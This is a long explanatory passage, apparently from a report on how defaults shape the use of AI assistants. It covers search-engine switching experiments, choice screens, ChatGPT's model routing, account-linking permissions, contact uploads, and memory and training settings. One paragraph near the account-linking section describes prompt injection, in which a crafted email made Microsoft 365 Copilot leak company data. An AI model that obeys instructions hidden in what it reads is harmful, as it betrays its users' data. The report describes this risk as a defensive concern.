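Web search offers better evidence on why people stay, because researchers have changed people's search engines and recorded what happened next. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches until two months after the first survey.

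One group had to choose a default search engine and got step-by-step help setting it. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing, while 14% of the few Bing users chose Google. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that people use Google because they think it's better, since almost everyone who had it by default also chose it when asked.

Another group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose a default without payment. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those then kept Bing. That is about 19 of every 100 people offered the trial, compared with about one in 100 of those who chose without one. The 19 is a share of everyone offered the money, including those who refused it, so the gap can't be explained by only people who already liked Bing taking part. Of those who kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected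 and 57% said they had got used to it.

The last group got $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, and then heard nothing more about it. Of the Google users in this group, 81% accepted. Among those who accepted, 66% were still on Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks, and 46% after two months. In the exit survey, 38% of those who had kept Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Applying those shares to the 46% suggests that, of every 100 people who accepted, about 17 stayed because they preferred Bing and about 19 because they forgot to switch back or were too lazy to.

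From these results Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching itself is very little trouble for people, but that 34% of users are persistently inattentive. This resembles the savings experiment in Afghanistan, where people stayed with a default they could have changed with a text message. Real preferences also varied widely. An offer of $1 brought Bing's share among Google users to 31%, so many of them hardly cared which search engine they used. At $25 the share was still only 74%, so the remaining quarter presumably cared quite a lot.

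The 1.2% is therefore a poor measure of what people would want if they knew both products. Someone who picks Google from a list chooses freely, and does so because they think Google is better. But that judgment rests partly on a belief about Bing that they have never tested, because the default made testing it unnecessary. Requiring a choice makes people pay attention briefly, but it doesn't change that belief.

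Allcott and colleagues used their estimates to simulate several policies. A choice screen when people first install Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would cost users the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would stay with a search engine they liked less. The most attractive option was to start everyone on Bing and show a choice screen some time later. That would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

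The simulations depend on the model, and the participants were paid survey takers who were better educated and richer than US adults generally. The experiment also covered only desktop computers. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that extends the method to iPhones, using a small script that changes the default search engine automatically. Its conditions include a list of search engines with Google last and one without Google.

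### Choice screens on phones

Governments have tried similar changes on a much larger scale. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares three interventions that targeted Google's position as the default search engine on Android phones. Google's market share fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than ten points in Russia and in Turkey.

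The 2023 draft by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo explains how the EEA, Russia and Turkey differed in their rules on Android's default search engine. In the EEA, only people setting up a new Android device saw a choice screen, and the list of search engines on it kept changing. Russia's screen went to all Android users and offered Google, Mail.ru and Yandex, a strong local competitor. Turkey required Google to change its contracts so that phone makers could negotiate a different default, but did not require a choice screen. Yandex had reason to invest in becoming the default there too.

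The comparison can't show that Europeans prefer Google or that Russians used it only because it was preset, because exposure to the choice screen and the quality of the available rivals changed together. In the 2023 draft, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that showing the EEA screen on every Android device would have reduced Google's share by about three points, which is more than the actual effect but still far below Russia's. A choice screen seems to work only if it includes a rival that people have heard of and might want.

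A later European rule shows the effect of exposure more clearly. From March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest technology platforms, required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) tracked daily use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries and 43 others. Judging by the trend in the other countries, EU use from 15 months after the rule took effect was about 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rule.

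Apple showed its browser choice screen to existing users when they opened Safari, and later removed the "Not Now" button. It also put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Android mostly showed the screen on new or reset phones, and usually left Chrome's icon where it was. Akesson and colleagues estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a choice screen. Their rough calculation starts from a survey in which 36% of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year.

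A 113% rise is compatible with only 1.2% of Google users picking Bing because the two percentages have different bases. For a browser with 1% of the market, a 113% rise adds 1.13 percentage points. Akesson and colleagues couldn't see how many people used other browsers, so they couldn't measure how much Safari or Chrome lost. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers, though the comparison with countries outside the EU is a reasonable safeguard.

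The design of a choice screen also affects what people choose. DuckDuckGo, which has an interest in the result, reports that a newer Android choice screen raised its selection rate by about 40% over the older version in countries where its name is about as well known as in the UK.

### Where assistants differ from search

Nearly twice as many US adults use ChatGPT as use Gemini, even though Google can put Gemini on phones and in search, while most people had to go to ChatGPT's website or download its app. Preinstallation evidently doesn't decide everything, because people still sought out a product they had heard about. It may matter more for late adopters, who are less likely to go looking. Meta AI's use varies little by age, which is at least consistent with this.

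Another difference from search is that people can add an assistant without dropping the one they have. Most people use one search engine for nearly everything, so search engines compete to be the default, but many chatbot users already have two assistants. This makes the default less influential, since people can try a rival without changing any settings. Trying a rival should also correct some mistaken beliefs about quality, which Allcott and colleagues found to be an important barrier in search.

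But those beliefs go out of date faster with assistants. Someone who tried a free chatbot early in 2025 and found it poor has little idea what it can do now. Assistants are also harder to compare than search engines, because fluent writing makes wrong answers hard to tell from right ones. So a person may have three assistants installed and still keep asking the first, partly from habit and partly because nothing has prompted them to compare again.

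If the findings on search engines carry over, most people shown a list of assistants on a new phone would choose the one they already know, usually ChatGPT. Letting them choose after a few weeks with an unfamiliar assistant would probably change more minds, but designers would also have to account for whatever the assistant had learned about its user by then.

### Competition measures on default assistants

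In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolized online search. The court's September 2025 remedies still let Google pay for default placement, but require it to share some search data with qualified competitors. Kandula and colleagues explain that the remedies also limit default agreements to one year. The court also barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app. A phone maker can therefore take money for making Gemini the default and still offer a competitor, but nothing requires it to ask the phone's owner which assistant they want.

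Sharing data may do little to change what people use. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if Bing had Google's data, the share of its results pages that get a click would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their analysis more speculative than the rest, but the estimate fits their finding that reversing the order of Bing's results, which made them visibly worse, had no clear effect on how many people used Bing.

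The EU's Digital Markets Act provides for choice screens for virtual assistants, browsers and search engines. But the duty covers only virtual assistants that the European Commission has designated, and its first designations, in September 2023, included none. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let competing AI services work with the Android features that Gemini uses. These proceedings concern the side button and the wake word more than choice screens. Both features matter because a rival assistant that can't respond to either is a weaker substitute, even for someone who has chosen it.

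Meta's assistant is built into WhatsApp, and in October 2025 Meta changed the app's business terms to exclude competing general-purpose chatbots from January 2026. A choice screen would be of little use in WhatsApp if Meta allowed only one assistant there. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms the same month.

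In December 2025, when a new Japanese law on smartphone competition took full effect, Apple began letting iPhone users in Japan open a competing voice assistant with the side button.

### The model behind the name

OpenAI, like other providers, offers several models in its assistant, ChatGPT, including fast ones and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying and cost more to run. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users got GPT-4o unless they picked another model from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an automatic router, software that selects a fast model or a reasoning model for each message.

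Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave usage figures that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% with the old menu to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, who were paying for better models, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison reads the low earlier figures as a sign that few people ever used the menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

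The jump of 17 percentage points among Plus subscribers resembles a default effect, but it may have other causes, because OpenAI changed the models, the menu and the router together, in a week when many people were trying out the new release. Altman didn't say how much of the rise came from routing and how much from people deliberately asking for more thought. Low use of reasoning models also doesn't prove that people were missing out, since many everyday questions don't need them.

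The router also changed what people thought of the product. Altman wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" because the router broke for part of a day just after the launch. Users had no easy way to tell that a weaker model was answering, and Altman promised to show more clearly which model was in use. Within a week the menu offered "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and Altman advised that "most users will want Auto", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025). This advice openly endorsed the default, and it may be good advice for someone who can't judge which questions need more thought.

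On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended the router's automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives the likely reason in its headline. OpenAI later gave free users a "Think" button, as The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports. Using it takes one tap, but users have to recognize when a question would benefit from it. If people behave as they did with the old menu, most won't use it.

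This default is fairly benign if judged by whether users' reasonable guesses about it would be correct, since most people expect a free service to give them the cheaper version. They are less likely to guess that pressing the button might get them a better answer to the same question, and a person who gets a poor reply may conclude that AI is bad at that sort of question.

Paying users have more control, though the default keeps changing for them too. An OpenAI help page for GPT-5.5 describes a setting that turns automatic switching on or off. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, paid users could keep its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In October 2026, GPT-6 became the default for most paying users. Reports differ on which model free users get. Loupia (2026), in *GPT‑6 pour tous*, reported that they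 were beginning to get a lighter GPT-6, while OpenAI lists their model as GPT-5.6 Luna.

When OpenAI changed to GPT-6, it automatically moved paying users whose menu was set to "Latest" to the new model and left those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name on that model. Users who had deliberately picked "Latest" had agreed in advance to such changes, but for those who had never opened the menu, OpenAI replaced one default with another.

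## Linking accounts, apps and contacts

A new assistant can't see a person's mail, calendar or files until someone links them. Often the user does this, for example by connecting ChatGPT to Gmail. A company that owns both the assistant and the mail service can also link the two in advance. Some assistants prompt users to upload their contacts, which shares the phone numbers of people who haven't agreed to it.

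### One link from start to finish

To get ChatGPT's help finding a hospital letter in Gmail, a user picks the app in the settings, presses "Connect", signs in to the account and reviews the permissions ChatGPT requests, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. The sign-in happens on Google's page, so ChatGPT does not receive the password.

Each permission, which developers call a scope, covers a kind of data and what the assistant may do with it. Gmail has separate scopes for reading messages, for sending them, and for full control, including permanent deletion. Write access lets the assistant change the mailbox, which read access does not. Sending is technically a form of writing, but it affects other people and is much harder to undo than a bad draft.

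When the user approves, Google issues a token, a long string of characters that ChatGPT sends with each request to Gmail. The token allows only certain kinds of access, and Google can cancel it without the user changing their password. It usually expires after about an hour, but ChatGPT can use a second token to get new ones without the user signing in again. A link made to find one email can therefore still work months later.

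ChatGPT adds its own permission settings, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes. "Always ask" makes ChatGPT request approval before reading anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking but requires approval for changes. "Allow all actions", available only for some apps and accounts, removes the extra prompts. These settings are easy to misread, because switching from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask" makes ChatGPT ask more often but doesn't narrow the scope of its access token.

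ChatGPT may also send a linked app relevant parts of the conversation and, if memory is on, relevant memories, as OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks the design app Canva for a business flyer. Canva may receive from ChatGPT's memory the detail that the business is dog-walking. Canva then handles that information under its own terms.

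Disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT stops future access, but what ChatGPT has already read can remain in old chats, saved files and memory. Deleting the memory doesn't disconnect Gmail. To remove a hospital letter, for example, the user has to disconnect Gmail, delete the memory and delete the chat. Google gives similar advice for Gemini, which might still use information from old chats after a person disconnects an app, or find it in the app again if they only delete the chats. Even deleting the original email may not affect Gemini's answers for days.

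### When one company owns both ends

Google has changed Gemini's defaults repeatedly. In April 2025, most apps were on by default for personal users, according to its help text. The same month, Google (2025) told organizations that it would turn on Gemini's access to Workspace, Google's mail, calendar and document service, unless administrators chose otherwise. In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature that draws on a person's Google apps to tailor answers. It also reset existing links to Workspace and Photos, so people who had them had to decide again whether to connect those services.

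As of June 2026, Google described some apps on Gemini's wider list of Connected Apps as working with Gemini automatically unless the user disconnects them. Once a user has turned on Personal Intelligence, it is also on by default in every new chat, and switching it off affects only the current chat.

Linking one app can require users to accept several other settings. In March 2026, Google required users of Personal Intelligence to have Keep Activity on, which saves their Gemini chats. To use Photos with it, they also had to turn on Face Groups (which sorts pictures by the faces in them), identify their own face, and let Google estimate missing locations. Someone willing to let Gemini search their holiday pictures might not want to agree to any of these other requirements.

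Whether users get this choice also depends on where they live. In September 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* listed the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria as places where the feature was unavailable. People there don't have to decline the prompt, but those who want the feature can't have it.

Because of the Digital Markets Act, Google also lets EU users decide whether seven of its services, including Search, YouTube, Maps and its advertising services, may share personal data with other linked services. This choice is separate from the Connected Apps switches. As of August 2026, Google's *About DMA & your linked services* lists Gemini, Photos and Workspace among the services that are always linked in the EEA outside Germany. Germany is probably an exception because Google gave the German competition authority separate commitments in 2023. Elsewhere in the EEA, several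 dozen services stay linked even if a user unlinks all seven.

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, with no way to opt out. At launch, the change did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Microsoft made account connections opt-in when it added them to Copilot on Windows in October 2025, even for its own Outlook and OneDrive. But Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for employers, can draw on any mail, chats and files the employee is allowed to open, without the employee linking anything.

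### Italy's case against Google

In July 2024 the Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case about the screen where Google asks for consent to link its services. In *investigation launched against Google for unfair commercial practices* (2024), the Authority said that Google appeared to give inadequate information about what consent would allow, how many services it covered, and how to consent for only some of them. It also alleged that Google's way of asking could lead the average consumer to agree to something they would otherwise have refused.

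The case ended on November 21, 2025 with commitments from Google. According to the Italian Competition Authority (2025), Google will describe the consequences of consent more accurately, name the range of services involved, including Gemini, and explain how to limit consent to certain services. It will also tell users that the vast majority of features work the same without linking. The last point probably matters most, because a person who wrongly believes that refusing will break Maps or YouTube has a strong reason to agree.

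The remedy does less for people who have already answered. Google must send each of them a notice that summarizes their choice and points to the new information, but that choice stands unless they change it. Much of the evidence on defaults suggests that many people who agreed because of the old wording won't change their answer. Asking everyone again would have been a stronger remedy. The announced changes also cover only the information Google gives users, although the Authority had also been suspicious of the techniques Google used to obtain consent.

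### Other people's phone numbers

ChatGPT users can opt in to uploading their phone's contacts to find people they know, for instance for group chats. In an April 2026 help page, OpenAI says it takes only phone numbers, not names, and deletes the contact list after checking for matches. It may keep the numbers in hashed form, as codes produced by a formula.

The same number always produces the same code, which lets OpenAI recognize a contact who signs up later. OpenAI stores the codes with the account of the person who uploaded them. It could therefore tell that several users know the same person, even if that person has never opened ChatGPT.

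Hashing protects phone numbers less than it protects good passwords. There are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card using a fast hashing formula can compute the codes for all of them in seconds. Anyone who obtained a list of codes could then look up the phone numbers, unless the company had mixed in a secret key. In a 2021 study of how messaging apps find contacts, Christoph Hagen and colleagues demonstrated several ways to reverse hashed phone numbers.

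Non-users can do little when someone imports their contact details. OpenAI relies on its own and its users' "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require the contact's consent. It also says that people's ability to exercise their data rights may be limited because contact importing takes only seconds. That is a weak reason, since OpenAI may keep the codes on its servers for future matching.

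Contact uploading can capture nearly everyone's phone number even if most people decline to use it. Suppose a person's number is in 100 phones and each owner has a 5% chance of uploading their contacts. If the owners decide independently, the chance that nobody uploads the number is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Friends influence each other's choices, so the true figure would differ.

The social network Bluesky chose a more protective design. According to techyes' *Bluesky find your friends privacy*, it matches two people only if each has the other's number and both have opted in, and it first asks users to prove that they own their number. It also hashes the two numbers as a pair, which raises the number of possible inputs from ten billion to ten billion squared, a large gain unless an attacker already knows one of the numbers. People find fewer of their friends this way, which may be why other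 companies don't do it.

### What people do with permission screens

Research on phone permissions gives some idea of how people respond to requests for access. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an Android app's permissions when installing it. At the time, people had to accept the full list of permissions to get the app. Android later switched to asking while the app was in use, and a 2017 study by Bram Bonné and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks under that system. Participants accepted 84% of requests, but were not comfortable with about 10% of the permissions they granted. One of their main reasons for accepting or refusing was whether they expected the app to need the data.

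Signing in to a website with an account from another service resembles linking an account to an AI assistant. Serge Egelman tested Facebook's sign-in in a laboratory experiment published in 2013, varying how trustworthy the website was, how much data it requested and how the consent screen was laid out. None of these changes had a visible effect, probably because participants didn't read the screen. Still, 15% refused to sign in with Facebook, citing privacy, and 88% broadly understood what data the sites would collect.

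Egelman's participants were therefore able to make a choice, but they were not well informed about the particular request. They seem to have decided about Facebook sign-in generally and applied that decision to every site. If people treat assistants the same way, a provider that asks for five scopes when it needs two will lose very few users, and users will have little protection against the three it doesn't need.

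In a 2022 study, David Balash and colleagues found that 67% of the 214 participants whose Google accounts they examined had authorized at least one outside app. Participants worried more about apps seeing personal details such as their email address than about apps accessing their calendars, messages or stored files. This is nearly the reverse of how much access those permissions give. The researchers suggest that people may extend their trust in Google to the apps that connect to it.

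### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could read an advertising identifier, which lets companies recognize the same phone across different apps, unless the owner found the setting to block this. Most owners left the identifier available. Apple's App Tracking Transparency then replaced the opt-out with an active choice by requiring apps to ask first, with a prompt offering "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow".

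Estimates of how many people agreed differ widely. The analytics company Flurry put the share at about 4% in the US and 12% worldwide in the first weeks. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, reported roughly 40% that year. Its competitor Adjust reported 25% in 2022 and 34% in 2023.

Reported consent rates differ partly because they count different people. Suppose a quarter of owners have set their phones to refuse all tracking requests, and 40% of the rest agree when asked. The consent rate is then 40% among people who saw a prompt and 30% among all owners. This difference in counting can't explain a gap as large as 40% versus 4%, which would require nine in ten owners to have blocked the requests. Early figures also came from a period when many apps had not started asking, and each company had data from a different set of apps.

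Even on the higher 2021 estimate, most people who were asked refused tracking that most had previously left on. Apple's wording surely contributed, because few people like the idea of an app "tracking" them. Competition authorities have also objected to the system's design. The French authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, partly because users could refuse tracking once but had to confirm their consent twice. The Italian authority fined it about €98 million that December.

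The low rates contrast with the 84% acceptance that Bonné and colleagues observed for ordinary permissions. A user who gives a photo app access to the camera gets something visible in return, while advertising tracking mostly benefits someone else. Users probably accept a request to read their mail at a rate nearer 84% when they have just asked for help with an email. I would be surprised to see the same figure in a sign-up flow, where they have no task in view.

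### Bundles, buttons and repeated requests

People linking Google apps to ChatGPT can choose which apps to link, but must approve every permission requested for each one. Google's permission screen can show these permissions as separate checkboxes, but leaving one unticked produces an error, and OpenAI tells the user to go back and press "Select all". Workplace administrators have finer control because they can turn off particular actions, such as editing files, and ChatGPT then requests only the permissions that the remaining actions need.

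Gemini's March 2026 screen for Personal Intelligence offered "Connect all", "Choose apps" and "Don't connect". Refusing took a single tap, but choosing apps individually took more effort than accepting everything. Even then, Gmail, Calendar and Drive came as a single item, "Google Workspace".

Companies can also steer people through the design of buttons. In an article from about 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, showed that the payment app Venmo made "Connect Facebook" the boldest option during sign-up. The group recommended giving the options equal visual weight, making "no" the default, and keeping all requests for data out of onboarding.

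Gemini sometimes asks for permission to connect an app only when the user tries to use it. Google says that when a user types @ and names an app that isn't connected, Gemini will either connect it or ask permission. Asking at that moment lets the user judge whether the task needs the data, but it also puts some pressure on them, because refusing means going without the answer they were waiting for. The best arrangement would be access that expires after one task. ChatGPT's "Allow once" comes close, but it approves a single action and leaves the app linked.

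Some products repeat a request after the user refuses it. A journalist at Android Central complained that Gemini "keeps asking" about Personal Intelligence. Repetition makes acceptance more likely because the requests usually stop only when the user agrees. A person with a 10% chance of agreeing each time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of agreeing within ten requests. People with firm views won't behave like this, but someone who is tired or in a hurry might. Recent versions of Android stop an app from showing a permission prompt again after two refusals, but that limit doesn't apply to an assistant's own invitations to link accounts.

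### How much access the useful functions need

Companies reasonably argue that an assistant is less useful without context. Google introduced Personal Intelligence with the story of an employee who needed a van's license plate number while standing at a shop counter. Gemini found the number in a photo and the van's exact model in Gmail. Google chose this example, but most people who have searched through old email will see the appeal.

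It supports some kinds of access much better than others. The table lists several tasks and the least access each needs, using distinctions available in Google's own permission system.

| Task | Least access needed | What broader access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a letter the user pastes in | None | The rest of the mailbox |
| Find a free hour for a meeting | Busy and free times | Event titles, guests and places |
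| Summarize one document | That file | Every other file |
| Find an old email | Reading the whole mailbox | Sending and deleting |
| Send a reply the user has approved | Sending | Reading all other mail |
| Plan a trip based on past ones | Reading years of mail or photos | Changing or deleting them |

The van's owner did need to give Gemini broad read access, because the task was to find a picture without knowing where it was. Gemini did not need to change or send anything. Most of the other tasks need less access, and many requests, such as help with an essay or a recipe, need no link at all.

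A single link can cover several unrelated functions. Gemini's Workspace connection covers searching Gmail, editing tasks and making lists in Keep, Google's notes app. A person who only wants to dictate a shopping list therefore has to make the same connection as someone who wants their mail summarized. A scope also limits what data an assistant may read, but not what it uses that data for. In the US, subscribers who connected Workspace to find an email could also get answers personalized from their Gmail.

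Combining permissions creates a further risk, because an assistant may treat instructions hidden in an email as if the user had given them. Willison has warned about assistants that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. In 2025 researchers showed that a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data, which Microsoft has since fixed. Someone who only wants to find old messages does not need to let the assistant send mail, and doing so adds to the risk.

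## Memory and model training switched on from the start

An assistant can learn a great deal about a person from conversation alone, without access to their email. The memory setting controls whether the assistant can draw on that information in later conversations, and the training setting controls whether the provider can use it to train models. On personal accounts, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally start with both turned on.

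### How an assistant remembers

A language model keeps nothing from a conversation once the conversation ends. If ChatGPT mentions someone's daughter by name in a new chat, software has added her name to the text the model reads before replying. Memory therefore needs a store of information about the user and a way to choose what to add to each new conversation.

ChatGPT fills part of that store by taking notes. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, explain that the model can call on several tools during a chat, including one named "bio" that saves, updates and deletes notes about the user. Suppose a woman asks for a dinner recipe and mentions that her son is allergic to nuts. The model may use the tool to add a sentence about the allergy to the list of saved memories on her account. When she asks for birthday cake ideas months later, the model can read that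 sentence along with her question and suggest cakes without nuts.

ChatGPT can also draw on old chats from which it hasn't saved a memory. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once said they liked Thai food. ChatGPT may take that into account when the user asks what to have for lunch. A saved memory stays on the list until someone changes it, but what ChatGPT draws from old chats can shift over time, so OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything the user always wants it to remember.

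Users can read the saved memories one by one. OpenAI's newer "improved memory" instead keeps rewriting a broader summary. OpenAI warns that this summary may leave out details that ChatGPT remembers, so a user who finds no mention of their divorce in it can't conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten the divorce.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude used to condense a person's chats into a summary every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics during the conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one in the settings. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats. Claude then brings the relevant passages into the current conversation, where the user can see that it searched.

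Anthropic also changed its default. When individual subscribers first got automatic memory in October 2025, they had to turn it on themselves, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025). By the time Anthropic extended memory to free users in March 2026, it was on by default, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory*.

Gemini's memory reached the UK on April 29, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users*. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes the setting as on by default. Yet Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated six days later, lists Memory among the features for which Google relies on users' consent under British and EU data protection law. It is hard to see how users consent to a setting that was on before they saw it, unless Google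 asks them in some other way.

### Forgetting, deleting and refusing training

Suppose a ChatGPT user mentions that he has epilepsy and later wishes he hadn't. He could turn off memory, delete the chat, or turn off "Improve the model for everyone", ChatGPT's model training setting, but each of these has a different effect.

If a user has told ChatGPT about a diagnosis, turning off memory stops it from using the diagnosis to personalize other conversations. The chat stays in his history, though, and OpenAI may still train on it. If he turns memory on again next year, ChatGPT may pick up the diagnosis from the old chat. If he deletes the chat, a saved memory from it may remain. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that memory and training have separate settings and that refusing training leaves saved chats in place, so turning off training affects neither the chat nor the saved memory.

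To remove a diagnosis from ChatGPT's memory, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, then check files, archived chats and linked apps for other mentions. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. To keep future chats out of training, the user also has to turn off a separate setting.

Deleting a chat can have different effects in different assistants. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want to stop Gemini from using something in it to personalize answers. Deleting a Claude chat also used to remove its contents from Claude's memory, within about a day. Since Anthropic redesigned the feature, the related memories stay until the user deletes them separately, so users who still rely on the old rule will leave memories they meant to erase.

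The assistants also differ in how they treat conversations held while memory is paused. Claude never adds them to its memory, even after the user turns memory back on, whereas ChatGPT may use them later. In Gemini, a user can turn off personalization for a single chat, but Google warns that Gemini can still save that chat and use it to personalize another one. All three assistants offer a temporary or "incognito" chat for conversations the user wants kept out of memory, but the user has to choose it before starting to type.

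Gemini users cannot keep their chats out of training without losing other features. One setting, Keep Activity, controls both saving chats and using them to train Google's models, and Google turns it on by default for adults. When it is off, future chats don't appear in the user's history, although Google still holds them for 72 hours. Gemini also loses its connections to services including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Spotify.

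ChatGPT once had a milder version of this problem. Users who turned off training in the settings also lost their chat history, unless they knew to file a request on a separate privacy site. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has since separated the two, so there doesn't seem to be a technical reason why Google couldn't do the same.

Google at least warns users fairly directly. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes a notice in the app that begins, "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI," and tells users how to stop this for future chats. Google trains on audio recordings and shared video from Gemini's live mode only if the user opts in, but transcripts of those conversations fall under Keep Activity, which is on by default.

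A user who has opted out of training can still contribute a chat by accident. If they press thumbs up or thumbs down on a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Feedback to Gemini can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats. OpenAI also has separate training settings for voice and for material from Codex, its coding tool, so turning off "Improve the model for everyone" doesn't opt a user out of all training.

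### What six companies' policies allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the chatbot policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked from its sign-up, chat and settings screens. This produced 28 documents, six of them for OpenAI. The researchers sorted the relevant passages by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

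The researchers found that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thin because its written policies didn't mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova, and their summary table marks Amazon's default as "Not Specified". They are also inconsistent about Google, reporting no clear way to opt out in the text but listing one in the table. Google's Keep Activity setting may explain this, since turning it off stops training but also disables much else.

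Policies are also limited evidence of what companies do. Many of the documents say that a company "may" use chats for training, and King and colleagues assume that it does unless the company says otherwise. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but it doesn't establish how many chats a company uses or what it removes from them first. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

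The table combines their findings for Copilot and Meta AI with more recent information from the other three providers. It covers personal accounts.

| Assistant | As of | Memory at the start | Training at the start | How to refuse training | How long the provider keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2026 (memory default: May 2025) | On | On | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | In the history until the user deletes them |
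| Gemini | May 2026 | On | On for adults | Settings & help, Activity, "Turn off" | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat |
| Claude | August 2026 | On, except for sensitive topics | On, with the switch shown at sign-up | Settings, Privacy, "Help improve our AI models" | Up to 5 years for training if the user allows it; otherwise 30 days after deletion |
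| Copilot | May 2025 | On | On | Opt-out available | Not indefinitely |
| Meta AI | May 2025 | Personalization offered | On | No clear route | Indefinitely |

The memory controls are in a different part of the settings from the training controls, so a person who finds one won't necessarily find the other. ChatGPT's memory controls are under Personalization, Claude's have their own page, and Gemini's were under "Personal context" when the feature reached the UK.

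Opting out of training mostly affects future conversations. After a ChatGPT user opts out, new conversations aren't used for training, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google's switch also applies to future chats, and deleting old ones doesn't remove copies that human reviewers have already seen. Anthropic says that when a user opts out, it also stops using their stored chats in later training runs, though it doesn't remove them from runs already under way. By the companies' own accounts, a Claude user who discovers the switch after a year gains more by turning it off than a ChatGPT user does.

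King and colleagues also object to how companies word these switches. They see "Improve the model for everyone" as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing. That may be too harsh, because better models do benefit other people and it is fair to tell users so. The label more clearly fails to explain what the user is agreeing to. "Use my chats to train OpenAI's models" would explain it and be nearly as short.

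### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

On August 28, Anthropic announced its move from opt-in to opt-out training in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users would see a pop-up asking about training, and new users would choose during sign-up. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not accounts for businesses, schools or governments. Anthropic later moved the date for the new terms from September 28 to October 8 (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

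The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* reproduces the pop-up, which had a large black "Accept" button for the new terms and a faint "Not now". The training switch was much smaller and already on. Someone who pressed "Accept" to get back to work without turning the switch off, perhaps assuming the button covered only the usual legal terms, also agreed to training.

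Leaving the switch on also raised the retention period from 30 days to five years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the data used for training in de-identified form and won't use deleted chats in future training. The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed, even to ask a single question.

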